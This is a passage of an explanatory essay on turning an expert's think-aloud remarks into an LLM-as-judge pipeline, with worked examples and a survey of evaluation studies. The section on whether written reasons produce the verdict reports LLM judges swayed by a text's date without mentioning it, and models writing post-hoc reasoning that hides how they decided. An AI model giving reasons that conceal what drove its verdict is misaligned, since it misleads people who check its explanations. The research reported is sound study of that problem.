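> "It costs money. Well, everything costs money, so it's the lottery thing again. Hang on, though, they'd be cutting the night buses. That's a problem with this plan in particular, and getting people to work was the whole point, so it's serious. I'd like to know how many cleaners we're talking about. I'd say point six."

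The developer divides the transcript into segments and codes them for cues, checks and exceptions. A cue is something in the text that catches Ruth's attention, a check is a question she answers about it, and an exception is a circumstance that overturns the usual answer.

| What Ruth says | Code | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|---|
| "everything costs money" | Cue | The complaint would fit almost any plan |
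| "it's the lottery thing again" | Check | Does the complaint apply to every realistic alternative? |
| "they'd be cutting the night buses" | Exception | The objection gives a reason why this plan is worse than the others |
| "getting people to work was the whole point" | Check | How much does the argument depend on the claim under attack? |
| "so that's serious" | Check | How far does the objection refute that claim? |
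| "I'd like to know how many cleaners" | Cue | The objection gives no numbers |
| "Point six" | Verdict | (Kept for fitting the combination rule) |

Ruth's transcript for the lottery objection contained the check for general complaints but not the exception, because that objection didn't call for the exception. The developer therefore needs recordings of varied objections, including some that look alike and get different ratings.

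From "So that's serious", the developer can tell which question Ruth answered but not how she answered it. The remark about cleaners is also hard to use, since she may have lowered her rating for the missing number or just been curious. The developer leaves it out for now and looks for similar remarks in the other recordings. An LLM could do a first pass of the coding, but a person should check it, because the LLMs that Wurgaft and colleagues tested agreed only moderately with human coders. The transcripts in that study were also about arithmetic.

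### Criteria and prompts

The codes give four steps, each of which the LLM carries out in a separate call:

| Step | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1. Target | State in one sentence the claim that the objection attacks. If it attacks several, choose the one the argument depends on most. |
| 2. Centrality | Suppose this claim is false. How much of the support for the argument's conclusion is lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all)? |
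| 3. Strength | Suppose a reader fully believes the claim. How much of that confidence should the objection take away, from 0 to 1? Ignore whether the same complaint applies to other options. |
| 4. Generality | List three alternatives that people might realistically choose. Does the complaint apply to all of them? Answer no if the objection gives a reason why this option is worse. |

The word "realistically" comes from Ruth's interview about the lottery objection. The last sentence of the strength prompt keeps the LLM from counting generality twice. For each of the last three steps, the LLM gets the argument, the objection and the target claim, but not its scores from the other steps, so a high centrality score can't raise the strength score.

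Some developers skip the criteria and give the LLM the expert's full explanations. Hamel Husain describes his version, critique shadowing, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, on hamel.dev. He used it at the software company Honeycomb to judge database queries that an AI had written from plain-English requests. The prompt contained information about the query language, some guidelines, and three queries with critiques and verdicts based on the judgment of the company's expert, Phillip Carter. One query for counts per hour was bad, according to its critique, because it covered only a single hour, which is too short to show an hourly pattern. An expert might not think of that rule before seeing a query that breaks it.

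Critiques can leave the trade-offs unexplained, though. In one of Husain's made-up examples, an assistant cancels a flight without asking the user to confirm. The critique describes this as a critical oversight, but the assistant passes because it did what the user wanted. In another, an assistant asks for an account number without first verifying who the user is, and fails for a critical oversight. An LLM that reads both has to infer why only the second oversight was bad enough to fail.

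### The combination rule

With separate steps, the developer can write the trade-off down. Suppose the LLM gives these results for Ruth's two objections:

| Objection | Centrality | Strength | General? | Ruth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 0.9 | 0.65 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Buses | 0.9 | 0.7 | No | 0.6 |

Centrality times strength is 0.63 for the buses, which is close to Ruth's rating, but 0.59 for the lottery, which is far too high. So the developer multiplies by a third number, g:

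$\hat{y} = c \times s \times g$

Here ŷ is the predicted rating, c is centrality and s is strength. If the complaint isn't general, g is 1. For general complaints, the developer tries different values of g on the 60 building cases and keeps the one that brings the predictions closest to Ruth's ratings. If that value is 0.5, the lottery objection gets a predicted rating of 0.29.

Subtracting 0.3 for a general complaint would fit these two objections just as well, but it would give a general complaint with a product of 0.2 a score below zero instead of 0.1. The building cases should therefore include a few weak objections to distinguish the two rules.

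Ruth supplied the idea that generality matters, but she never said that a general complaint loses half its value. The developer got that figure from her ratings, so if the finished judge works, those ratings are part of the reason.

Ordinary code should do the multiplication. Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues give the same advice about a judge for oil-drilling reports in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025. Their judge compares a machine-written sentence with a human's on eight weighted criteria. Whether the main operation matches counts for 50%, and miscellaneous details count for 6.25%. If there are no miscellaneous details, the LLM skips that criterion, and the remaining weights add up to 93.75%. Scaling them back up to 100% raises the main operation's weight to 53.3%. A program will do this correctly every time, but an LLM that also has to judge the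 sentences may make mistakes.

Benzine and colleagues compared this set-up with a short prompt that asked for a single score, and with a version in which the LLM did the arithmetic itself. Large models given the detailed criteria agreed better with human experts. Small models misapplied individual criteria, so the extra structure made their scores worse.

### Testing on held-out cases

The developer now runs the pipeline on the 100 objections set aside at the start. A colleague of Ruth's rates the same objections without seeing her ratings, and the same LLM rates them using only the official rubric. Suppose the average distances from Ruth's ratings are:

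| Rater | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Colleague | 0.10 |
| Pipeline | 0.12 |
| Same LLM with the rubric only | 0.15 |

To test whether the pipeline really beats the rubric, the developer subtracts the pipeline's error from the rubric's for each objection. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, their average has a standard error of 0.12/√100 = 0.012. The improvement of 0.03 is then 2.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. However, errors on objections to the same argument tend to be correlated, so the true standard error is somewhat larger.

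These results would justify using the pipeline instead of the rubric, but they wouldn't show that Ruth's explanations caused the improvement, because the developer also fitted g to her ratings. It would be fairer to compare the pipeline with the rubric plus a correction fitted to the same 60 ratings.

### Revising after a disagreement

Some of the pipeline's mistakes will come from gaps in the criteria. Suppose that in a later batch, Ruth rates an objection to the argument that hospitals should give scarce livers to the sickest patients. The objection is that doctors can exaggerate how sick their patients are. Ruth gives it 0.6 and the pipeline gives it 0.3.

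The developer first has Ruth rate the objection again, without showing her the pipeline's answer, in case her first rating was a slip. She gives 0.6 again. The pipeline's separate steps gave 0.8 for centrality and 0.75 for strength, which multiply to 0.6, so the whole difference from Ruth's rating comes from the penalty for generality. The LLM had listed waiting time, age and a lottery as alternatives, and concluded that people can cheat under any system.

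Ruth explains that a doctor can't easily fake a patient's age or the date he joined the waiting list. Some cheating is possible under every system, but this complaint is much more serious for a system based on need. She had not made that distinction in any of her recordings. The developer changes the generality prompt to ask whether the complaint applies about as strongly to each alternative, then reruns every stored case. The lottery objection should still get about 0.3, since rich families can pay for a private school just as easily if their child fails an entrance exam.

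The liver objection can no longer serve as a test case, because the developer has used it to change the prompt. The same would apply to any of the 100 held-out objections that the developer examined this closely. After several revisions, Ruth has to rate a new batch of objections.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a real disagreement of this kind in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*. Their pipeline marks practice answers for the New South Wales end-of-school exams. One economics question asked students to "discuss" the consequences of a growing deficit. The official glossary allows points for or against, but the team had set the pipeline to require both. It gave 1 mark out of 4 to an answer that covered only the harmful consequences, while a tutor gave the same answer 4 and called it a model response. The pipeline had recorded a reason for the mark, so the team could trace the low score to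 the interpretation of "discuss". Xu and colleagues also question whether the answer deserved the tutor's full marks.

Sometimes the expert's judgments should change instead. When Carter read the LLM's critiques at Honeycomb, he realized that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases. This is useful, but it complicates the test, because the spreadsheet Husain sent him already contained the LLM's verdict and critique for each query when he filled in his own. If Carter adopted some of the LLM's views, agreement would have risen without any improvement in the judge.

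### InteractEval

Chu and colleagues' InteractEval system is probably the most direct published attempt to turn think-aloud remarks into an LLM judge. It rates summaries of news articles for coherence, fluency, consistency with the article, and relevance.

On a video call, each of the four human experts read the definition of one quality at a time, along with four articles, their summaries and the summaries' scores. The experts said aloud why they thought each summary had got its score. Four LLMs received the same material and wrote lists of things to consider.

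GPT-4 then turned the combined remarks into a checklist:

1. It picked out at most five themes for each quality, such as structure or logical flow.
2. It sorted the remarks under the themes and dropped any that seemed redundant or confusing.
3. It wrote a yes/no question for each theme and divided it into narrower questions, so that "yes" was always the good answer.
4. It checked the questions and merged those that overlapped.

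Another LLM call answered the questions for each new summary. The share of yeses, stretched to fit a five-point scale, was the score.

The finished checklist for coherence has nine questions. Three of them are about level of detail: whether it is consistent, whether it avoids sudden shifts, and whether it is balanced across all key points. Since every question counts equally, level of detail makes up a third of the score. That weight comes from how GPT-4 happened to divide the questions, not from an expert's decision.

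In the examples that Chu and colleagues print, the checklist includes a human's point about the correct use of pronouns but omits human points about emotional language and capitalization, which is reasonable for a checklist about coherence. Its questions about repetition, key actors and a consistent level of detail closely follow an LLM's list.

### How well InteractEval worked

Chu and colleagues tested InteractEval on SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Three annotators had scored each summary, and the target was their average score. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with those averages for a 10% sample, with GPT-4 as the judge. In G-Eval, the LLM reasons step by step before giving a score. CheckEval uses a checklist, as InteractEval does, but its researchers chose the themes themselves.

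| Method | Coherence | Fluency | Consistency | Relevance | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.619 | 0.629 | 0.664 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| CheckEval | 0.573 | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.570 | 0.620 |
| InteractEval | 0.650 | 0.798 | 0.783 | 0.626 | 0.668 |

The four InteractEval figures average 0.714, not the reported 0.668, so either the average or at least one of the four figures must be wrong. The other two averages are correct.

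If 0.668 is right, InteractEval leads G-Eval by only 0.036. A rough calculation that treats the results as independent suggests that, with about 160 summaries, the lead would have to be about 0.13 to stand out clearly from chance. The lead in fluency is larger than that. But Chu and colleagues took the GPT-4 results for the other two methods from the CheckEval paper, which may have used a different 10% of the summaries.

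Chu and colleagues also built checklists from human remarks alone and from LLM remarks alone to find out what the humans had contributed. They conclude that humans are better at coherence and fluency and LLMs at consistency and relevance, although none of the differences between the human and LLM checklists was statistically significant.

The combined checklist significantly outperformed the checklist from four LLMs on fluency and consistency, and the one from four humans on consistency. This is the best evidence in the study that adding human remarks helped. However, the combined checklist drew on eight contributors, twice as many as either of the others. Chu and colleagues found that more varied remarks tended to give better checklists, so adding four more LLMs might have helped too. Averaged over all four qualities, the combined checklist wasn't significantly better than those based on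 a single human or a single LLM.

The experts were also explaining other people's scores rather than thinking aloud in Ericsson and Simon's sense, and nobody recorded the scores they would have given. The LLMs had the same task, which may be why their checklists did about as well. InteractEval is therefore weak evidence about whether Ruth's account of her own rating would help an LLM reproduce that rating.

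In the version published in 2025, InteractEval also beat other methods on ELLIPSE, a collection of 6,482 essays by people learning English. This makes it less likely that the method works only for news summaries. But the judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old. A current model might apply the checklist more accurately, or might judge so well without it that the checklist adds nothing.

### Whose verdicts were the test

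Developers have drawn on experts in several other ways, and they have often tested the result against other people's verdicts.

| Judge | What the experts supplied | Whose verdicts were the test |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Explanations of scores that others had given | Three other annotators |
| hamel.dev | Verdicts with written critiques | The same expert |
| Benzine and colleagues | Scoring instructions drawn from expert annotators | Human experts, probably including those annotators |
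| *Transforming Expert Insight into Scalable AI Assessment* | Interviews and past feedback | A panel from the same profession |
| Xu and colleagues | Nothing directly (the team used official syllabus and marking documents) | One tutor |
| Goldfarb and colleagues | Interviews about AI outputs | Mostly other experts, who applied the written standards |

Husain's project has the closest match between the expert and the test. After three rounds of changes to the prompt, the LLM and Carter agreed on more than 90% of queries. About half the queries were bad, so chance agreement would have been about 50%, and 90% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.8. This is an impressive result for so little work. But Carter saw the LLM's verdicts, and Husain revised the prompt in response to disagreements between the two, so agreement on new queries might be lower. Husain also didn't report how well the LLM did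 when given Carter's verdicts without the critiques.

Amazon's protocol, which the company used for workplace training materials, avoids one of these problems by hiding the automated scores from the experts while they rate. An LLM takes the experts' comments on a theme, such as whether a scenario feels realistic, and writes a definition, a scoring rubric, examples for each level, and standards for checking that the measure works. The team then compares the LLM's scores with the experts', studies the experts' reasons where the scores differ, revises the rubric, and tries again.

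So far Amazon has reported only the starting point, a rank correlation of 0.37 with the experts. The LLM's ratings were also slightly too high on average. The correlation is based on 60 ratings of 13 pieces of content, so the true value could be much higher or lower. It also doesn't show how much the later rounds would help, which a developer would most want to know.

In the Australian study, GPT-5 with a direct prompt came closer to the tutor's marks than the pipeline did. Xu and colleagues gave it the syllabus, the definitions of the question verbs and five answers with the tutor's marks, then asked it to mark 37 others. Its marks agreed with the tutor's at a weighted kappa of 0.64. The five marked answers may explain part of the advantage, since they gave GPT-5 some information about how this tutor marks. The tutor was also working under time pressure and made a few mistakes, so a closer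 match doesn't necessarily mean better marking.

The pipeline did better when Xu and colleagues compared explanations. Two other LLMs preferred its explanations to the tutor's for 26 of the 37 answers, with 11 ties. But the LLMs' criteria came from the same official marking principles that the team had built into the pipeline. On the study website that uses the pipeline, users overrode only 92 of 3,166 marks. As the team points out, users may have agreed with the remaining marks or just left them alone.

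Forum AI has published the most detailed figures, though they are the company's own. Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards labeled the test cases, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The LLM judge reached an F1 of 0.81 for sorting sources into six types, 0.97 for spotting state-controlled outlets and 0.86 for neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues measured agreement between the two experts on the same three tasks with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and got 0.83, 0.69 and 0.72. Because F1 and alpha are different measures, we can't tell from these figures whether the judge agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other.

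The judge was much less successful at ranking whole answers by source quality. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the experts', even though it labeled individual sources well and used the experts' formula. The AI-written rubrics did worse, at 0.14 and 0.16. Many answers probably had similar average scores, so a few mislabeled sources could change their order. A developer who checks only the separate steps could miss the poor ranking.

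These tests measure how well the judge applies Forum AI's written standards. In an earlier post, *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, Forum AI says it revised its criteria until the experts recognized the resulting judgments as ones they would have reached. The post gives no figures, and experts may accept a reasonable verdict that they wouldn't have reached on their own. Forum AI could check for this by having the experts it interviewed rate a hundred new answers before seeing the judge's verdicts.

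## Whether an LLM applies a criterion as the expert meant it

An LLM judge can fail such a test even if its written criteria are exactly the ones the experts use, because it may interpret the words differently. Suppose Ruth marks objections down for offering "weak evidence". Most of the hundreds of objections she has read cite nothing, so she counts a survey of one city as fairly good evidence and an anecdote as weak. Her written criterion doesn't include this comparison, so an LLM that learned the phrase largely from medical research might call both weak.

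*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous terms from vague ones. An ambiguous term has several distinct meanings, as "alternative" does if it may or may not include abolishing private schools. A vague term, such as "weak", has one meaning with a fuzzy boundary. A developer can fix an ambiguity by writing a definition, but even a long definition of "weak" leaves borderline cases for somebody to decide. If the expert doesn't decide them, the LLM will, usually without any sign that a decision was needed.

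### Grammar, cohesion and depth

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They had five AI judges rate samples from seven public datasets that humans had already rated. Three were inexpensive LLMs (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). The other two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Every judge got the same criteria and descriptions of the levels, with no graded examples.

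The table shows how often the three LLMs and Jev gave exactly the human score on three of the criteria, and how often a single human rater matched the others.

| Criterion | AI judges | Human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion of essays by English learners | 36–45% | 45% |
| Grammar of the same essays | 0.4–19% | 50% |
| Depth of a chatbot's conversation | 4% | 58% |

The descriptions for cohesion mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional words, but the levels for grammar differ only in whether errors occur "throughout" or are "many", "some", "minimal" or "few or no". The human raters had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew how many errors "some" meant in that group. The judges had no such reference point, and on average they scored grammar between one and two levels too low. The criterion described the top level as "native-like facility",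 which may also have lowered their scores. The whole criterion for depth was that the system "discusses topics in depth". The raters apparently scored it relative to what could be expected of a chatbot, and each judge matched them on only one conversation in 25.

A comparison between two sets of chatbot replies more clearly separates a criterion's wording from how raters apply it. Both sets used the same wording for the criterion on whether a reply was interesting, but raters gave the top level in 59% of their ratings for one set and 35% for the other. The LLM judges scored the first set 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low and the second at most 0.3 too low. Raters seem to have used "very interesting" to mean interesting compared with the other replies in the set. The sets also differed in other ways, so this isn't conclusive.

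Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory because they arrived at it by looking through the judges' errors. The judges might instead share a tendency to avoid top scores, or habits from similar training data. The Decider is also a partial exception. In one of its modes, it matched the human scores on 51.0% of the essay ratings, almost the same as a human rater's 51.4%, with no more information than the other judges had. Perplexity has disclosed nothing about the Decider's training that explains this.

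On all seven datasets with rating scales, the LLM judges agreed with one another more than with the humans, and more expensive models and longer reasoning didn't change that. So if three LLMs agree about what Ruth means by "weak", they may share a misreading.

More encouragingly, adding one level to every essay score raised the rate of exact matches from 13–30% to 47–60%, though Rao and Callison-Burch chose that correction using the same essays they tested it on. Jev also ranked the essays about as well as a single human rater did. So the judges distinguished better essays from worse ones fairly well, and their errors were mainly in where each level began. Thirty or forty of Ruth's ratings might be enough to correct this kind of error, but no correction to the scale would fix an LLM's misreading of her criterion.

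LLM judges also have trouble noticing what is missing from a text. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports this problem with AI-written clinical notes. In one experiment on 38 pairs of notes, a two-stage checker scored 0.83 at distinguishing notes by their omissions, where 0.5 is chance, but it detected only 31% of the omissions at a false-alarm rate of 9%. An LLM would have to think of the obvious reply to the lottery objection before it could mark the objection down, as Ruth might, for missing that reply.

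### Reversing the criterion

An LLM judge may also give too little weight to the work it is grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had an LLM decide whether answers to medical questions met criteria written by clinicians. They trained a separate program to predict the LLM's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone. Its predictions were better than chance and scored above 0.8 on some measures.

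This result is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems. Answers fail a demand for the exact dose of a drug more often than a demand for a polite tone, so even a perfect judge's verdicts could be partly predicted in the same way. To address this problem, Bagaria and colleagues ran two further experiments. In one, they kept the criterion fixed and gave the judge one answer written to meet it and another written to violate it. The judge correctly reversed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs. A judge that flipped a coin for each answer would have got both right 25% of the time. In the other, they kept the answer fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers from one model and 32.2% for answers from another.

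The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. Another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria, and may have caused some of the failures. Current models would very probably do better. The experiment is still worth copying because it is so easy to run. In the pipeline for Ruth, an LLM judges whether a complaint applies to every realistic alternative. The developer can also have it judge whether at least one realistic alternative avoids the complaint, and check that the two answers are opposite.

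### When a cheap judge is enough

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* seems to support the opposite conclusion. In this experiment, inexpensive LLM judges graded answers to 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in the scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Much more expensive models gave nearly the same scores.

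The experiment also tested which part of the rubric was responsible. On 12 of the questions, the judges graded again with the official answer but without the criteria and levels. Their reliability, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable, was 0.888, compared with 0.880 for the full rubric. When the official answer was also removed, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7% of full marks. The main exceptions were a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could work out for themselves.

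Both studies can be right, because the Taiwanese experiment had no human markers and so measured whether the judges agreed with one another. Rao and Callison-Burch also found that they do. GPT-5.6 Luna, a judge in both studies, was practically interchangeable with costlier models on the exam questions but gave the human score on only 14% of the essay ratings. An official answer also turns much of grading into comparing two texts, like the matching that Suto and Greatorex saw GCSE examiners do, so the judge hardly needs to know what anyone means by "some errors".

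The method was not informative for the exam essays, which had no official answers. The judges placed all six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another, both with a 26-level rubric and with no guidance. The essays may have been that similar, but nobody can tell without human marks.

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that removing the criteria reduced agreement with humans more than removing the reference answer did, the reverse of the Taiwanese result. Its tasks presumably allowed many good answers, which made any single reference less useful. It also reports that descriptions of the middle scores made little difference, as one would expect if a phrase like "some errors" gives little information to a reader who hasn't seen the other essays.

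Ruth's objections, which have no official answer, are much more like the essays than the exam questions.

### Cases in place of definitions

Since much of what Ruth means by "weak" comes from cases, a developer could put some cases in the prompt. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an LLM could reason from precedents as a common-law judge does. It would decide whether a new post is more like one that moderators allowed or one they removed, instead of applying an abstract definition of hate speech.

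In *Aggregate vs Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026), experts gave about 3,000 scores to 300 product ideas and disagreed substantially over fine distinctions. An LLM judge that saw one expert's past scores agreed with that expert more than a judge that saw a mixture of several experts' scores did. This offers some support for the idea that people use the same words for different standards, although an expert who scores more generously than her colleagues would produce the same result.

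An LLM may still apply a criterion differently from an expert when it is given examples of her judgments. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), LLMs assessed whether passages from legal cases were enough to explain the outcome. Even with a legal expert's own comments as examples, they mostly reached only "fair" agreement with her, the conventional label for a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. The sample was 30 documents, so the true figures could be quite different.

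Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a way to find borderline cases. An LLM applies several paraphrases of the same policy to one case, and if the verdicts differ, the system sends the case back to the people who wrote the policy. The developer could do this with "weak evidence", "little support" and "thin evidence", then ask Ruth only about the objections where the verdicts differed. This wouldn't catch a misreading that stays the same under every paraphrase, so it might have missed the low grammar scores.

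### Criteria drift

So far Ruth's meaning has stayed fixed, but people also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift. They watched nine software developers use a tool that turned the developers' criteria and grades into automatic checks on an LLM's output. The LLM was extracting the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

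Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how often the LLM broke this rule, they wanted to require it only of most entities. Others discovered that they had never settled what they meant by a criterion. Everyone had a rule against hashtags, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. One developer didn't want the LLM to extract "#Nike" at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol, and both got the same automatic check, which suited only one of them.

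Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find out what their criteria are. They doubt that more time would solve this, because the participants were adapting their standards to the LLM's outputs. This seems too pessimistic for someone like Ruth. The participants were new to the task and graded for only a few minutes, so much of the change in their standards may have been ordinary learning. But Ruth will face the same problem when the objections change, for instance when a new model starts writing them.

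In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested more experienced judges over a longer period. Sixty-three researchers at Duke University rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea in their own field. Typically about three weeks later, they rated six AI-generated ideas and the same human-written one, without having been told that an idea would be repeated.

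The researchers' two ratings of the repeated idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues call all this drift, but much of it may be noise, since ratings that go up one week and down the next have no consistent direction. The importance the raters gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly.

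Between the two rounds, the team fitted an LLM evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick the second set of AI ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but that comparison is misleading because ratings of the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds rose by 0.44. After correcting for each person's change on that idea, the team found no gain (−0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.6). A real improvement of 0.4 is still possible within that margin, and the correction is unreliable because it rests on one repeated idea per person.

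An LLM judge can come to agree less with people even if neither changes. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge that becomes less accurate because the cases differ from the ones its developer had in mind.

If these results apply to Ruth, the list of considerations in a single transcript, and their rough importance, should stay accurate for some time, but the point at which she finds a complaint "too general" may shift. The transcript also can't contain considerations she hadn't yet needed for any objection. A developer can have her rate a couple of dozen objections before recording starts, so that her early learning is over. Later batches should include a few objections she has rated before, to show whether she has become harsher. Ripple-down rules had an advantage here because experts added each correction when a case required it.

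### AI judges and structured reasoning

Some criteria depend on what the reader already knows. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, compared a pipeline for analyzing collections of documents with a single prompt. The pipeline prompted an LLM to look for unstated assumptions, notice what was absent, find patterns and challenge its own conclusions. The single prompt did not include these steps. The 758 documents were about machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy.

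AI judges clearly favored the pipeline, by 15.6% to 32.0% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and by somewhat less with GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Of four experts who didn't know which analysis was which, two preferred the single prompt's because it was more concrete and stuck to the facts, one preferred the pipeline's for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

The pipeline did best with the AI judges on surfacing assumptions, but the experts who preferred the single prompt thought the pipeline was stating what everyone in their field knew. A hand surgeon doesn't learn much from reading that surgeons assume patients will do their exercises. According to the study, specialists already know most of what their literature leaves implicit, so an LLM that makes it explicit will impress another LLM but bore a specialist.

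Four experts in three fields are too few to show what experts in general prefer, and one of them agreed with the AI judges. The AI judges were hardly divided. When they chose the better analysis without any scoring criteria, they picked the pipeline's 96.2% of the time. The preference therefore didn't come from a badly written rubric, and rewriting the rubric may not remove it.

Xu and colleagues used LLMs to decide whether their exam marker's explanations were good. Developers should be careful about doing the same with a judge pipeline, because LLMs may favor explanations laid out in steps whether or not they help anyone. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs’ Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) similarly reports that weaker judges accepted more wrong answers when the answers came with reasoning. Stronger judges were more selective, and sometimes used the reasoning to judge more accurately.

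### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

An LLM judge usually gives reasons for its verdict. Reading them can help check that it applied a criterion as Ruth would, but only if those reasons influenced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached false labels to pairs of texts and had six LLMs choose the better text and give a reason. In one experiment, they dated one text 1950 and the other 2025, then swapped the dates. The table shows how many percentage points more often a judge chose a text when it had the newer date, and how often the judge's reason mentioned the date.

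| Judge | Factual answers: effect of date | Mentioned it | Creative writing: effect of date | Mentioned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The most extreme case was Claude 3 Haiku. The date moved its choices between pieces of creative writing by 71 points, but it never mentioned the date. Preferring the newer text is much harder to defend for a story than for a factual answer. Facts go out of date, so the preference is at least defensible there, which may be why two models stated it.

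These are older models, and the response format may have made the problem worse. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for two fields, the chosen text and the reason. If the models filled them in that order, the reason came after the choice and couldn't have contributed to it. People who explain a choice afterward can also leave out what influenced them, as the stocking shoppers did.

Putting the reasoning before the verdict helps only if the model hasn't effectively decided already. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a judge that reasons first has settled on a verdict by the end of its reasoning, and the verdict it then gives just repeats that decision. A model can also settle on an answer before it starts reasoning. In experiments reported in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a simple statistical probe could read a model's final answer from its internal activity before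 it had written any reasoning. When the experimenters pushed that activity toward another answer, the model often changed its answer, and some of the reasoning it then wrote used false premises or didn't support the conclusion. These experiments tested LLMs on answering questions rather than judging work, but there is no obvious reason why judges would behave differently.

The reasons a judge gives may still be useful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. For example, a judge could prefer a story partly for its dialogue and partly for its date but report only the dialogue, which would be a true but incomplete reason.

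Two evaluators can also give the same verdict for different reasons. In *Beyond Agreement*, Cotoranu (2026) compared how people and LLMs justified their ratings of technical explanations. The LLMs' justifications were more alike than people's, which varied even when people gave the same rating.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make the reasons count. They labeled summaries as the work of an LLM or of older software, sometimes falsely, and found that the labels shifted the judges' explanations as well as their rankings. Their remedy has three steps:

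1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, quoting passages from the source, and can't edit the notes afterward.
2. It scores each criterion using only those notes.
3. It adds up the weighted scores to rank the summaries.

Tapwal and colleagues report that this made the judges much less sensitive to labels than their baselines. A label could still influence the notes, but it can't easily change the verdict without leaving a trace in them.

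The pipeline for Ruth already has part of this protection, because ordinary code computes the final rating from the separate scores. It is less clear how the LLM arrives at each score. If it writes a paragraph about an objection and then gives 0.65 for strength, the developer can replace the paragraph with one that calls the objection hopeless and check whether the score falls. The developer can also add that a famous philosopher wrote the objection. If the score rises and the paragraph still mentions only private schools, the paragraph doesn't fully explain the score. Whatever these tests show, it is better to hide an objection's author from the LLM judge, as it is with Cooper's human raters.

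## Judging in steps or as a whole

Even if the LLM in Ruth's pipeline scores every step exactly as she would, somebody still has to choose a rule for turning the scores into a rating, and a bad rule can produce a wrong rating from good scores. The alternative is to give the LLM all the instructions in one prompt and have it give the rating directly, as Ruth does when she says "point three".

### Four combination rules

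An average counts every score equally, as InteractEval's share of yeses does. A weighted sum gives some scores more influence than others. For yes/no criteria, *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* gives a common version:

$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the work meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is its weight. Faults, such as an invented citation, get negative weights. The denominator sums only the positive weights, so work with every merit and no faults scores 1.

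A weakest-link rule takes the lowest score as the verdict. A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines the next step. A simple tree for objections might check the logic first. If the logic scores below 0.5, that score becomes the rating. Otherwise, the rating is the average of all the scores.

The table applies these rules to three invented objections.

| | Objection A | Objection B | Objection C |
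|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Clarity | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Originality | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Logic | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **Average** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Weighted sum, half the weight on logic** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.77 |
| **Weakest link** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| **Decision tree** | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Ruth would presumably reject A, because its logic fails, and approve of C, which makes a familiar point well. The average doesn't distinguish them. The weighted sum ranks them correctly but still gives A half marks, and the weakest link rejects C merely for being unoriginal. The tree does best here, but a small change in the logic score can change its rating sharply. If an objection scores 0.9 on everything else, raising its logic score from 0.49 to 0.51 raises its rating from 0.49 to 0.80.

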